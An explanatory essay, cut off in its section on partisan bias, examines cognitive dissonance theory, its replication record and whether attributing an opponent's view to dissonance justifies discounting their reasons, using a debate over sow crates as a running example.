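# Cognitive dissonance and how far to discount people's stated reasons

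## What cognitive dissonance is and what it means to discount a reason

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort that, according to a theory in social psychology, people feel when their beliefs, values or actions conflict. The American psychologist Leon Festinger published the theory in 1957. He compared the discomfort to hunger because it pushes people to relieve it, which they can do by, for example, changing a belief. People now use the term in everyday speech, often about their opponents. They may say that a meat-eater's doubt that pigs suffer on farms is "just cognitive dissonance", or say the same about a campaigner's certainty that pigs do. Anyone who says this is asking listeners to discount a stated reason, which means giving it less weight because of facts about the person who offers it. Whether listeners should do so depends on what the speaker is alleging and what they wanted the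 reason for.

### Festinger's theory

Festinger's basic unit was the cognition, by which he meant any piece of knowledge, opinion or belief about the world, oneself or one's own conduct. Many pairs of cognitions are unrelated. Two related cognitions are consonant if one follows from the other, and dissonant if, considering those two alone, the opposite of one follows from the other. The social psychologists Carol Tavris and Elliot Aronson, in *What's Worse Than Lying to Others?*, give the example of a woman who smokes two packs a day and believes that smoking could kill her. "Follows" here covers what a person would ordinarily expect as well as what logic requires, so two cognitions can clash for one person and be compatible for someone from a different culture.

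In Festinger's theory, the discomfort is stronger when the clashing cognitions matter more to the person, and weaker when more of the person's other cognitions fit with the conduct. If D is the total importance of everything that conflicts with smoking, and C is the total importance of everything that fits with it, the discomfort rises with the proportion D / (D + C). For example, with invented numbers, if the smoker's fear for her health has an importance of 6 and her enjoyment of cigarettes has an importance of 4, the proportion is 0.6.

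She can reduce the dissonance in several ways. She can change her behavior by quitting, which makes it consistent with her fear for her health. She can change her belief by deciding that the medical research is wrong, which removes the fear's weight of 6. She can change neither and add a justification, such as that smoking keeps her calm at work. If the justification weighs 5, the proportion falls to 6/15, or 0.4, although the fear remains. Or she can treat the matter as trivial, telling herself that everyone dies of something. If the fear then weighs only 2, the proportion is 2/6, or about 0.33.

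All of these count as dissonance reduction, including quitting, which is plainly sensible. The term describes what a change does for the person, whether or not the change was a good one. Only some of them alter what the smoker would say about the medical evidence, since someone who quits or shrugs can still describe the research accurately.

Festinger also thought that reality limits how far people can change their beliefs. A person who sees that the grass is green has great difficulty thinking otherwise, even if another belief would be more convenient. Beliefs change more easily when the facts are unclear or are mainly a matter of what other people agree on. If he was right, a motive can influence beliefs about what an animal feels more easily than beliefs about how many animals a farm keeps.

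### Inconsistency, discomfort and change

Festinger used "dissonance" for the theory, for the conflict between cognitions and for the resulting discomfort. Vaidis and Bran (2019), in *Respectable Challenges to Respectable Theory*, object that this is like using one word for going without food and for feeling hungry. They propose calling the conflict an inconsistency and keeping "dissonance" for the state it produces. How a person responds to that state is a separate matter, and psychologists have described many responses besides the smoker's, including denying responsibility and affirming a cherished value. Vaidis and Bran add that Festinger never settled whether reducing dissonance meant resolving the inconsistency or only easing the feeling, as a smoker does who shrugs and keeps smoking.

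The distinction matters because the everyday accusation combines three claims. When we say that someone believes something only to reduce dissonance, we claim that two of her commitments conflict, that the conflict troubles her, and that she adopted or kept the belief because it relieved the trouble. Usually the accuser has observed only the conflict. Festinger thought that some inconsistency is normal, since almost anything people do will clash with something else they think. An accuser who looks for an inconsistency in an opponent will therefore nearly always find one.

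The rest of the sequence doesn't follow automatically either. Some people notice an inconsistency, feel it keenly and leave it unresolved. Tavris and Aronson give the example of Shimon Peres, who was prime minister of Israel in 1985 when his ally Ronald Reagan visited a German cemetery where 49 Waffen-SS officers were buried. Peres called the visit a grievous error and Reagan a true friend, and he kept both judgments. Vaidis and Bran call it a logical error to infer earlier discomfort from a change of mind, though for decades researchers in their field took a changed attitude as the sign that dissonance had occurred. People change their attitudes for other reasons too, and they may respond to discomfort without changing their attitudes.

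### Rationalization, motivated reasoning, lying and error

Several related ideas are often called dissonance. One is rationalization, which means coming up with a reason for a belief or an act that one had already settled on other grounds. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes it as rational action in reverse. Ordinarily, a man who believes that an attacker threatens his life, and who wants to live, may shoot because of that belief and desire. In rationalization, he shoots first and then concludes that the other man must have been a threat.

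Dissonance is one explanation of why people rationalize, and Cushman gives two others. One is the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory. On this theory, people work out their own attitudes by watching what they do, much as an onlooker would, and they don't need to feel any discomfort to do so. For example, someone might notice her flushed cheeks and furtive glances and conclude that she is falling in love. The other explanation is impression management, as when a guest says he took the last cookie so that nobody else would have to feel awkward about it. So people can rationalize without feeling dissonance. They can also reduce dissonance without rationalizing, as the smoker does by quitting.

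These explanations are hard to tell apart by observing behavior. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) note that dissonance theory and its rivals often predict the same results in the standard experiments. They wrote Festinger's theory, Aronson's version of it and Bem's theory into simulated participants run on a language model, and put them through three classic experiments. Participants built on each theory showed the known shifts in attitude, while those without a theory showed none. The researchers had to adjust the simulations by hand until they behaved stably, so the match is weak evidence that any of the theories is true, but it does illustrate how hard it is to infer the cause of a shift in attitude from the shift itself.

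Cushman also points out that a rationalized belief can be true, sometimes for good reason, which matters for how far to discount it. An infant who crawls to a high ledge pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If she then forms the belief that heights are dangerous to make sense of what she did, she has invented a reason after the fact, but she has also learned something true, because natural selection shaped the instinct in response to that danger. Cushman argues that habits and social norms carry useful information in a similar way. It is unclear how often this happens in political argument. An inherited habit of eating pork, for example, may reflect good information about nutrition but no information about the mental life of pigs.

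Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favors a conclusion one wants. It is a broader category than changing beliefs to reduce dissonance. Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, which lead people to use the methods of reasoning they consider most appropriate, from directional goals, which lead them to use the methods they consider most likely to yield the conclusion they want. Dissonance can create a directional goal, but so can money, loyalty or hope. A shareholder may read her company's accounts too favorably because she wants to be rich, even if none of her beliefs conflict.

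Lying differs from all of these because the liar knows that what he says is false. Tavris and Aronson insist that self-justification is nonconscious, and they consider it more dangerous than lying because it hides the mistake from the person who makes it. A speaker's evident sincerity therefore helps a listener rule out a lie but does very little to rule out dissonance reduction. Plain error needs no motive. A smoker who underestimates the risk may have read an outdated leaflet, and her mistake may be convenient only by coincidence.

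### Ana and Ben

Suppose a town is debating a ban on sow crates, which are metal stalls too narrow for a breeding sow to turn around in. Ana, who eats pork, denies that the crates cause sows lasting distress. Ben, who has campaigned for the ban for ten years, says they do. Both cite studies that anyone in the town can check.

Psychologists call Ana's combination of caring about animals and eating them the meat paradox. The replication report *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* explains why it might affect what people believe about animals' minds. The capacity to suffer is a reason for moral concern, so people can eat an animal with an easier conscience if they think it can suffer only a little. Ana's claim resembles one of the justifications for eating meat listed by the psychologist Hank Rothgerber. *An Investigation of Meat Eating in Samples from Australia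 and Germany* reviews his list, which includes, under the heading of denial, "Animals don't really suffer when being raised and killed for meat."

That resemblance proves less than it seems to, because the sentence on Rothgerber's list is also a claim about animals, and a person could accept it, or Ana's narrower claim about crates, after reading the evidence. Ana may not even feel any dissonance. *Meat-eating justifications in Türkiye* notes that meat-eaters on average like farm animals, though less than people who eat no meat do, and that this raises the question of whether eating meat produces dissonance at all. *Disentangling the meat paradox*, a review of research on conflicted feelings about meat, separates dissonance from ambivalence, which is evaluating the same thing both positively and negatively. Ana may enjoy pork and regret the environmental damage without feeling any dissonance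 about crates. She does have a motive to believe her claim, because if crates cause lasting distress and she cares about that, her dinner becomes harder to defend.

Ben has a motive too, although fewer people would think to mention it. If the crates turn out to be harmless, he has spent ten years on a mistake. People tend to value things more when they have worked for them, which psychologists call effort justification and explain by dissonance. Tavris and Aronson hold that dissonance is strongest when something threatens a person's self-image, and a man who thinks of himself as a well-informed friend of animals would find it painful to learn that he had misjudged what harms them. Like Ana, Ben could have this kind of motive and still be right. He may have started campaigning because he had read the studies.

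### Three roles of a stated reason

When Ana says "the studies found no lasting distress", she may be explaining why she holds her view, giving an argument that others can examine, or offering testimony, which means asking people to accept something on her word. Often she is doing all three at once.

Philosophers have studied the explanatory role under the name of the basing relation. *The Epistemic Basing Relation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines this as the relation between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it. A person can have a good reason for a belief without holding the belief for that reason. In the entry's best-known example, from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a lawyer's client is accused of eight murders. The evidence points to the client in the first seven, and everyone assumes that he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer has absolute faith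 in fortune-telling cards, and the cards indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning which shows that the cards were right. He still believes it only because of the cards, since the case is so gruesome, and the wish to have caught the killer so strong, that the reasoning alone could never have convinced him.

Lehrer thought that the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, replied that a man who believes something solely because of the cards does not know it. Whichever of them is right, the lawyer's argument for acquittal is sound, even if he falsely tells the court that it is why he believes his client is innocent. A jury that rejected the argument on learning about the cards would convict an innocent man of the eighth murder. Philosophers make a similar distinction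 about actions. The encyclopedia's entry *Reasons for Action* distinguishes the reasons that favor an act, as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge them, from the reasons that guide the person who acts.

Testimony is different because the speaker's reliability is part of the evidence. Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, observes that speakers often ask their audience to accept some premises on trust. The audience normally may, since people are generally truthful when they have nothing to gain. If the speaker has a stake in the conclusion, and the listener knows nothing else that bears on the premises, the listener may reasonably withhold belief. Bondy's example is a known con man who offers financial advice. Doubting his premises because he is a con man is an ad hominem reply, one that answers an argument by pointing to the person who makes it. Yap, in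 *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, reserves the word "fallacy" for cases in which the personal attack is irrelevant. Bondy doubts that facts about a speaker can ever legitimately count against the step from premises to conclusion, which a listener can check without trusting anyone.

Suppose Ana would deny the distress whatever the studies had found, because she likes pork and does not want to feel bad about it. Then the studies do not explain her belief, and a neighbor who discusses them with her will probably not change her mind. Her assurance alone that the sows are fine is worth very little as testimony, since she would have given it either way. In less extreme cases, we can calculate how much to discount her word. But the argument from the studies is as strong as it was before, because Ana's diet does not affect which sows the researchers observed or what they measured. If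 the studies are bad, a reader can find the faults in their methods. Discounting Ana's word also does not support Ben's claim, since it only leaves the question where it was before she spoke.

The same treatment applies to Ben, because a motive weakens testimony only on points where it gives the speaker some reason to be wrong. If he says he has visited crate farms and seen sows in misery, his ten years of campaigning are a fair reason for caution, since misery is partly a matter of interpretation and he has a stake in how he interprets it. His campaigning is a much weaker reason to doubt him about how many farms near the town use crates, since his opponents could easily correct that figure.

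In practice, an argument usually includes some testimony. When Ana summarizes a study, the town has only her word for what it says until somebody reads it. The town must also trust her choice of studies, because five sound papers that report no lasting distress would be misleading if she had left out twenty that report it. Bondy notes that one may have good reason to reject the conclusion of an argument that is good in itself, because the argument fails to address well-known arguments on the other side. A suspicion about Ana's motive is therefore a reason to look for any studies she left out, but not a reason to ignore the ones she presented.

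## How common dissonance reduction is in experiments

People who attribute an opponent's view to dissonance often add that everyone reduces dissonance, so the opponent surely does too. Psychologists have tested the theory in a great many experiments since the 1950s, relying heavily on two designs. In one, researchers induce people to argue for something they oppose. In the other, people choose between two things they like about equally. Research since 2010 has raised serious doubts about both designs, but both still show an effect, though a smaller one than textbooks describe.

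### Arguing for something one opposes

In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith published the best-known experiment of this kind. Students at Stanford University spent an hour on deliberately dull work, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the work was enjoyable. Afterwards an interviewer asked all the students to rate how enjoyable the work had been, from -5 to 5. The average rating was -0.45 among students who told no lie, -0.05 among those who lied for $20, and 1.35 among those who lied for $1.

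Festinger and Carlsmith explained the result by how well each payment justified the lie. Twenty dollars was a lot of money in 1959, so a student who took it knew why he had lied. One dollar was too little to justify lying. A student who took it could not take back what he had said, but he could decide that the work had been fairly interesting, which made his statement seem less like a lie.

Psychologists call this design induced compliance. Later versions usually replace the payment with a reminder about choice. Experimenters ask participants to write an essay against their own view, remind some that they may refuse, and tell the rest to start. Participants who were told to start can blame the experimenter, so the theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse will move further toward the position in their essay.

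Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this prediction so far, reported in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and reviewers approved the design and the main analyses before data collection began. Nearly all the laboratories used tuition fees as the topic. At least a week before the experiment, most of the students rated how far they agreed that their university should raise its fees, and the average was about 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 9. In the laboratory, they read that a committee was considering a substantial increase.

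The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. The experimenter reminded the first group that they were free to refuse, and they then listed arguments for the increase. The experimenter told the second group to begin listing the same kind of arguments. The third group was also free to refuse, but wrote about other policies the university might look into. Everyone then rated the fee increase again. The averages below exclude some students, including those who had guessed the purpose of the study.

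| | Argued for higher fees, free to refuse | Argued for higher fees, told to begin | Wrote about other policies, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for higher fees after writing (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the first rating | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Psychologists usually express such differences as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical member of a group lies from the group's average. The reminder about choice made students feel freer (d = 0.77) but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. After the essay, the students who could refuse were very slightly less favorable to higher fees than those who had simply received instructions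 (d = -0.03), although the theory predicts the opposite.

Students who had freely argued for the fee increase moved toward supporting it by 1.00 point, compared with 0.47 for those who had written about other policies (d = 0.31). The second group moved nearly half as far without arguing for higher fees, perhaps because people who start near the bottom of a scale have more room to move up than down. Those who had argued for the increase still firmly opposed it, at 2.60 out of 9, so if dissonance moved them, it softened their opposition only a little.

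Earlier estimates were much larger. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found average effects of d = 0.81 and d = 0.51 in induced-compliance experiments. Vaidis and colleagues based their design on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, in which students wrote about banning alcohol on campus. That experiment found an effect of d = 2.40, with ten students in each group.

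Small groups probably explain much of the gap. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to critics of the replication, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reviewed about a hundred induced-compliance experiments and found a median of 13.5 people per group. With ten people per group, a difference must reach about d = 0.94 to be statistically significant on the usual test. If the true effect is smaller, only experiments in which chance exaggerates it will reach significance, and researchers are most likely to publish those. None of the earlier researchers had registered their analyses in advance, which would have made it harder to keep trying analyses until one gave a significant result.

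Researchers also used to exclude participants who refused to write the essay or who slipped in arguments for their own side. People with strong views are the most likely to do this and the least likely to change their minds, so excluding them leaves a sample whose attitudes change more easily. Vaidis and colleagues kept such participants in their main analysis. When they excluded them to match the older practice, choice still made no difference.

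### Whether discomfort caused the change

The essay writers reported feeling more conflicted than the students who wrote about other policies (d = 0.58) and somewhat more uncomfortable (d = 0.22). If that discomfort caused their change in attitude, the students who felt most conflicted should have changed their views the most.

The results were the opposite of what we would expect if conflict had changed students' attitudes. Among students who freely argued for higher fees, each extra point of conflict on the five-point scale was associated with an attitude 0.32 points less favorable to the increase. Vaidis and colleagues also compared essay writers with the neutral group while holding reported conflict constant. This should have shrunk the difference between the groups, but the difference grew from 0.46 to 0.63 points.

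This result fits the theory poorly but doesn't refute it. The students rated the fee increase first and described their feelings afterwards, so those who had eased their discomfort by changing their minds may have remembered less of it. Students who hated the idea of higher fees may also have felt worse while writing and been harder to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues did not design the experiment to separate these possibilities, and they note that dissonance researchers disagree about how feelings and attitude change should be related.

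Bem's self-perception theory offers another explanation of why the essays had an effect. A student might notice that she has just produced three arguments for higher fees and infer that she can't be entirely against raising them. Vaidis and colleagues think the reported discomfort counts against this explanation, because self-perception doesn't require discomfort. But the discomfort could have accompanied the change in attitude without causing it, and the relation between conflict and attitude gives some reason to suspect this.

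The arguments may simply have persuaded the people who wrote them. A student who spends five minutes looking for reasons to raise fees may think of one she had never considered, such as paying for more teachers. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule this out. The possibility matters for discounting because a student who changes her mind this way has responded to a reason, even if she looked at only one side.

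### The dispute over choice

Some dissonance researchers think the replication failed because the students who received instructions still felt too free. Their average rating was 4.44, close to the middle of the nine-point scale. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, psychologists who have long worked on the theory, argue that these students also experienced dissonance and changed their attitudes because of it. If so, both groups in the study were reducing dissonance, and finding no difference between them would be unsurprising. They repeat the objection in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a post republished by the site QOSHE, and add that Croyle and Cooper found the predicted change in only one of their two experiments in 1983. They question the choice to replicate such an unreliable result.

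In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalyzed the replication's data using how free each student reported feeling, instead of what the experimenter had said. Among students who argued for higher fees, only those who reported high freedom moved toward the position in their essay, as the original theory predicts.

Sleegers and colleagues reply that the experimenters could randomly assign the reminder but not the feeling of freedom. Strong opposition to higher fees may make a student both feel pushed into writing for them and refuse to change her mind. Students who generally feel in control of their lives may also be more relaxed about changing their minds, with or without dissonance. The reanalysis also showed that, among students who wrote about other policies, those who felt freer moved less toward supporting higher fees, which dissonance theory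 doesn't obviously explain.

The low-choice group's ratings of freedom were middling, but Sleegers and colleagues found nine earlier studies in which that group had felt even freer. The researchers who ran those studies had counted all nine as support for the theory. Sleegers and colleagues still accept that the ratings justify some skepticism about their own result. Consent forms now stress the right to withdraw more than they did in the 1980s, so it may have become harder to make volunteers feel that they have no choice.

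Critics have offered further explanations, including the pandemic, nervous experimenters and a short unrelated task before the essay. Sleegers and colleagues answer that if a brief task beforehand is enough to remove the effect, researchers should hardly expect to see it in everyday life, where people have always just been doing something else. This is also a good reply to anyone who wants to use these experiments to explain an opponent's politics, because the more specific the conditions an effect requires, the less reason there is to assume that a particular person met them.

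The Harmon-Joneses also mention an experiment with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The model's stated attitudes shifted to match its behavior, and they shifted further when the researchers gave it a choice about that behavior. The Harmon-Joneses suggest that this may be the best proof that people do the same, since the model must have learned the pattern from people. But such models' training text contains many descriptions of dissonance experiments, so the model could have learned the pattern from those.

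### Choosing between two things

Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice design in 1956. Participants rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank the set again. On average the chosen item rises and the rejected item falls, which psychologists call spreading. For about fifty years they took spreading as evidence of dissonance reduction, reasoning that the rejected item's good features conflict with having rejected it, so the chooser comes to think less of it.

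Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that spreading will appear even if nobody's preferences change. Their proof assumes only that rankings roughly measure what people like and that people tend to choose what they like.

Suppose 100 people rank fifteen posters, and all of them put a harbor scene seventh and a portrait ninth. They ranked quickly, so the results don't quite match their tastes. 75 of them actually prefer the harbor by four places, and 25 prefer the portrait by four places. The average preference is (75 × 4 − 25 × 4) / 100 = 2 places in favor of the harbor, the same gap as in the first ranking. Each person now chooses whichever of the two they actually prefer, then ranks all the posters again, this time accurately.

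For the 75 people who chose the harbor, its lead over the portrait grew from two places to four, an increase of 2. The 25 who chose the portrait first ranked it two places behind the harbor and later ranked it four places ahead, an increase of 6. The average increase is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 places. A researcher who didn't know their true tastes would conclude that choosing had changed their preferences, although nobody's tastes had changed.

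Many researchers had tried to avoid problems by adding a control group that ranked the posters twice without choosing. To make the groups comparable, they excluded from the choice group the roughly one quarter of people who chose the item they had first ranked lower. In the example, this removes the 25 who chose the portrait and leaves 75 people with an increase of 2. The control group still contains both kinds of people, so its average increase is 0, and the difference between the groups comes from removing people from only one of them.

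Chen and Risen then measured the size of the problem. In their first experiment, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had initially ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice before the second ranking and half after it, when the choice could no longer affect the ranking. The spread was 2.20 places for those who chose before and 1.75 for those who chose after, a difference that could easily be chance. In a second experiment, 100 students knew for certain that they would receive the print they chose, and the spreads were 1.94 for those who chose before and 0.94 for those who chose after.

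The gap of one place in the second experiment, about d = 0.38, narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) later pooled 43 studies that had corrected for the artifact, with 2,191 participants in all. They found almost the same effect, d = 0.40 (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and no sign that unpublished failures had inflated it. Choosing does seem to change preferences somewhat, although the studies averaged only about 51 people each and nobody has yet tested this design on the scale of the 39-laboratory replication.

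It is less clear that discomfort after the choice is responsible. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, had people rate a hundred snacks and then choose between pairs of them. In the key condition, participants rated the two snacks in a pair side by side instead of clicking on the one they wanted, and the higher rating counted as their choice. The ratings had already spread apart by the time participants submitted them. When they rated the snacks again shortly afterwards, part of the spread had disappeared. Participants also chose faster and more confidently when the spread was wider.

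Lee and Holyoak conclude that spreading helps people decide. On one account they discuss, a person starts with only a vague idea of how much she likes each snack, and a difficult choice makes her think harder and form a better estimate. Her later rating is then more accurate than her first, and an observer who discounted it as self-justification would discard accurate information. The experiment doesn't completely rule out dissonance, since someone could have privately settled on a snack and then rated the pair to match. But it does show that preferences can begin to shift before a person announces a choice.

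### Children and different cultures

If dissonance reduction appeared in very young children, it would be hard to explain as something people learn in order to look consistent. In 2007 Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom reported an apparent case in four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. They found three stickers that a child liked equally and let the child choose between two of them. They then offered the rejected sticker alongside the third. Children chose the rejected sticker 37 percent of the time, while the researchers had expected 50 percent if the first choice had not changed the children's preferences.

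Chen and Risen object that 50 percent was the wrong expectation. A child who likes stickers A, B and C almost equally may still have slight preferences, and there are six possible orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. If the child chooses A over B, only ABC, ACB and CAB remain. B beats C in just one of those three, so a child whose preferences never change should choose B over C about 33 percent of the time, close to the observed 37 percent. Children who received a sticker without choosing took the equivalent of B 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected when no earlier choice has revealed their preferences.

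In 2020, Alex Silver and colleagues ran a similar test in seven experiments with 189 infants who could not yet talk. After an infant chose one of two toys, the researchers offered the rejected toy alongside a new one, and infants tended to choose the new one. The researchers ran further experiments to check that infants were not just drawn to novelty or showing preferences they already had. If the result holds up, choosing can affect preferences before a child has any reputation for consistency to protect. The result doesn't show that the infants felt a conflict, and infants this young can't have made up reasons for liking a toy less.

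Evidence from different cultures comes mostly from the free-choice design. Steven Heine and Darrin Lehman reported in 1997 that Canadians justified their choices in this design but Japanese participants did not. Shinobu Kitayama and colleagues found in 2004 that Japanese participants did when prompted to think of other people. According to Vaidis and colleagues, this research suggests that people who see themselves mainly through their relationships rationalize choices less than people who see themselves as independent. But both studies came before Chen and Risen's critique. People whose first ratings are rougher will show more spreading even if their preferences are equally stable, so a difference between two countries might partly reflect how carefully participants filled in the forms.

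The replication covered 14 languages, and Vaidis and colleagues found no statistically significant variation between laboratories in how the essays affected attitudes. This is weak evidence that the effect is the same everywhere, because some laboratories tested only a few dozen students, too few to reveal modest differences, and all the participants were at universities.

### The group that waited for a flood

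Before any of these experiments, Festinger studied a small religious group in Chicago. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She predicted that flying saucers would rescue her followers before a flood devastated North America on December 21, 1954. Festinger and his colleagues Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretenses, along with several paid observers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that the believers made little effort to win converts before the predicted flood. When no flood came, Martin announced that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call it off, and the believers began contacting newspapers. This became the standard example of people who respond to being wrong by believing more strongly.

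Thomas Kelly's *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025) compares *When Prophecy Fails* with the researchers' recently unsealed archival notes. Kelly, an independent scholar and not the Princeton philosopher of the same name, argues that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew this.

The notes show that the group was recruiting eagerly before the flood was due. One follower, the physician Charles Laughead, had written to dozens of editors. According to the book, none of them printed his letter, but Kelly found it in a magazine from September 1954. Three days before the predicted flood, Riecken himself noted that newspaper publicity had led to a lot of recruiting. Kelly also found that the authors treated similar events differently. Early in December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, yet the book counts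 this period as one of little recruiting. On December 18, after a promised rescue had failed to happen, she spent an hour and a half with a visiting sergeant, and the book presents this as determined recruiting.

The researchers also influenced what they were observing. Martin's followers revered Riecken and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he openly scorned Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Laughead followed him, and when Riecken asked for help with his doubts, Laughead told him that he had given up almost everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his own doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened and began writing the message that the flood had been called off.

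Laughead's words very clearly express a motive to believe, but he said them to comfort a man who was faking a crisis of faith, so they are poor evidence of how the group would have behaved by itself. The group soon broke up. Within months Martin told a magazine editor that she had never really expected saucers to pick her up, and Kelly found no defense of the prophecy in the 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings. Researchers who studied other groups after failed predictions, among them Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses, generally found that conviction or recruiting declined.

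Some of Kelly's evidence is less decisive. People can go on believing something after they stop defending it in public, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife ever took back the prophecy. He also accepts that the group kept believing for a few days, and that Martin and the Laugheads gave up the prediction but held on for years to the belief in messages from space that had produced it. A defender of the theory could call this a way of limiting the damage, but it is a much more ordinary response than the one that made the book famous.

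The Harmon-Joneses wrote their 2026 post in response to a *New Yorker* article that used the case to question the whole theory. They don't name Kelly. They point out that Festinger and his colleagues set out five conditions for beliefs to intensify, and never said this would always happen or would last. They also argue that the study was only the starting point, and that thousands of experiments have tested the theory since. Both points are fair, but neither addresses Kelly's main finding that the group was already recruiting before the predicted flood, so its recruiting is no evidence that disappointment made it start. The large number of experiments is also weaker support for the theory if most of them had only a dozen or so people in each group.

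More controlled evidence comes from a 1975 study in which the psychologist Daniel Batson gave Christians an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who accepted the article as true then expressed a stronger belief that Jesus was divine. This result fits dissonance theory better than it fits most rival theories. However, Batson could not randomly assign people to accept the article. Those who accepted it may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how anxious they were about their faith, and this could have affected their later answers.

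### From an average effect to a number of people

The effect size d measures how far apart two groups are on average. It can be converted into the chance that a random person from the first group shifted more than a random person from the second. If individual changes follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, this chance is Φ(d / √2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For d = 0.31, it is Φ(0.22), or about 59 percent.

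| Comparison | d | How often the first person shifts more |
|---|---|---|
| Croyle and Cooper's 1983 experiment | 2.40 | 96% |
| Earlier meta-analyses of induced compliance | 0.81 and 0.51 | 72% and 64% |
| Argued for higher fees or wrote on other policies (39 laboratories) | 0.31 | 59% |
| Free to refuse or told to begin (39 laboratories, attitude after writing) | -0.03 | 49% |
| Free-choice studies without the artifact | 0.40 | 61% |

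The 59 percent is the chance that a randomly chosen person who wrote the essay shifts more than a randomly chosen person who didn't, not the share of people who reduce dissonance. If the essay had no effect on anyone, the figure would still be 50 percent (ignoring ties), because either person would be equally likely to shift more. Even with the effect, the person who never argued for higher fees shifts more in about 41 percent of pairs.

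We can't tell from the average what share of students were affected either. Students who argued for higher fees moved 0.53 points more, on average, than those who wrote about other policies. Every one of them might have moved an extra 0.53 points, or about 13 percent might have moved an extra 4 points while the rest were unaffected (0.13 × 4 = 0.52). Some might even have moved away from the position in their essay while others moved further toward it.

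Changes varied more among the essay writers (a standard deviation of 1.81) than among the neutral group (1.49), which suggests that the essay affected some people more than others. If the essay had moved a fifth of the writers an extra 2.5 points and the rest not at all, the averages and spreads would roughly match the results. Many other combinations would also fit, so this is only an illustration. To know how many students changed because of the essay, we would need to know what each would have said without writing it, and no experiment can observe that.

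Even a good estimate of the share of students who changed their attitude would include some who did so for reasons other than dissonance, such as finding a convincing argument. It would also miss students who eased their discomfort without changing their attitude.

The attitudes tested in these experiments also differ somewhat from the beliefs that people argue about. The researchers measured how much students favored a policy or liked a print, usually within minutes of a single act. Ana's claim that crates cause sows no lasting distress is factual, and she may have held it for years. Repeated meals might produce a larger effect than one short essay. But she and Ben can both look up studies, and that might constrain her belief more than anything constrains a person's taste in art. None of these experiments can show which influence is stronger.

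"Everyone does it" is reasonable if it means that nobody should consider themselves immune. Small shifts in attitude after people act or choose are real, and psychologists have not identified a kind of person who never makes them. The phrase goes beyond the evidence if it means that everyone shifts whenever two commitments conflict, or that discomfort has been shown to cause the shifts. Even a universal tendency would not support the claim that Ana believes what she does about sows because of dissonance, just as we don't reject a particular sum because everyone makes mistakes in arithmetic. It would also be as much a reason to doubt Ben as to doubt Ana.

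## Whether one side is more prone to it than the other

A bias that affects everyone equally weakens what both sides say, so it doesn't by itself favor either side. Suppose nine equally well-informed people have visited farms, and six tell the town that crated sows suffer while three say they don't. If the town suspects that everyone's wishes affect what they see and halves the weight it gives each visitor, 6 against 3 becomes 3 against 1.5, which is still two to one. The town would have reason to treat the groups differently only if one group distorted what it saw more than the other. Researchers can test for such a difference, and much of the work on it compares liberals and conservatives in the United States.

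Most of this research is about motivated reasoning in general. The researchers seldom measure discomfort, so even a clear difference between the sides wouldn't show that dissonance caused it. But anyone who attributes an opponent's view to dissonance is claiming that a motive has distorted the opponent's judgment, and these studies are relevant to that claim.

### Judging identical studies

Liberals and conservatives follow different news and start from different beliefs, so their opinions alone are weak evidence of how well either side reasons. Researchers try to get around this by asking people to evaluate information that is identical except for which side it favors. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to rate the methods of invented studies on whether it deters murder. The methods were the same whether the study found that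 executions reduced murders or increased them, but on average both camps rated the research as better when it supported their view. In a 2003 experiment by Geoffrey Cohen, Democrats and Republicans both liked a welfare policy more when they read that their own party supported it.

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 experiments of this kind, with 18,815 participants. They expressed the bias as a correlation, which is 0 if people rate both versions alike and positive if they prefer the version that suits their side. The correlation averaged 0.235 among liberals and 0.255 among conservatives. The average difference between the two groups within each study was 0.009 (95 percent confidence interval -0.020 to 0.038).

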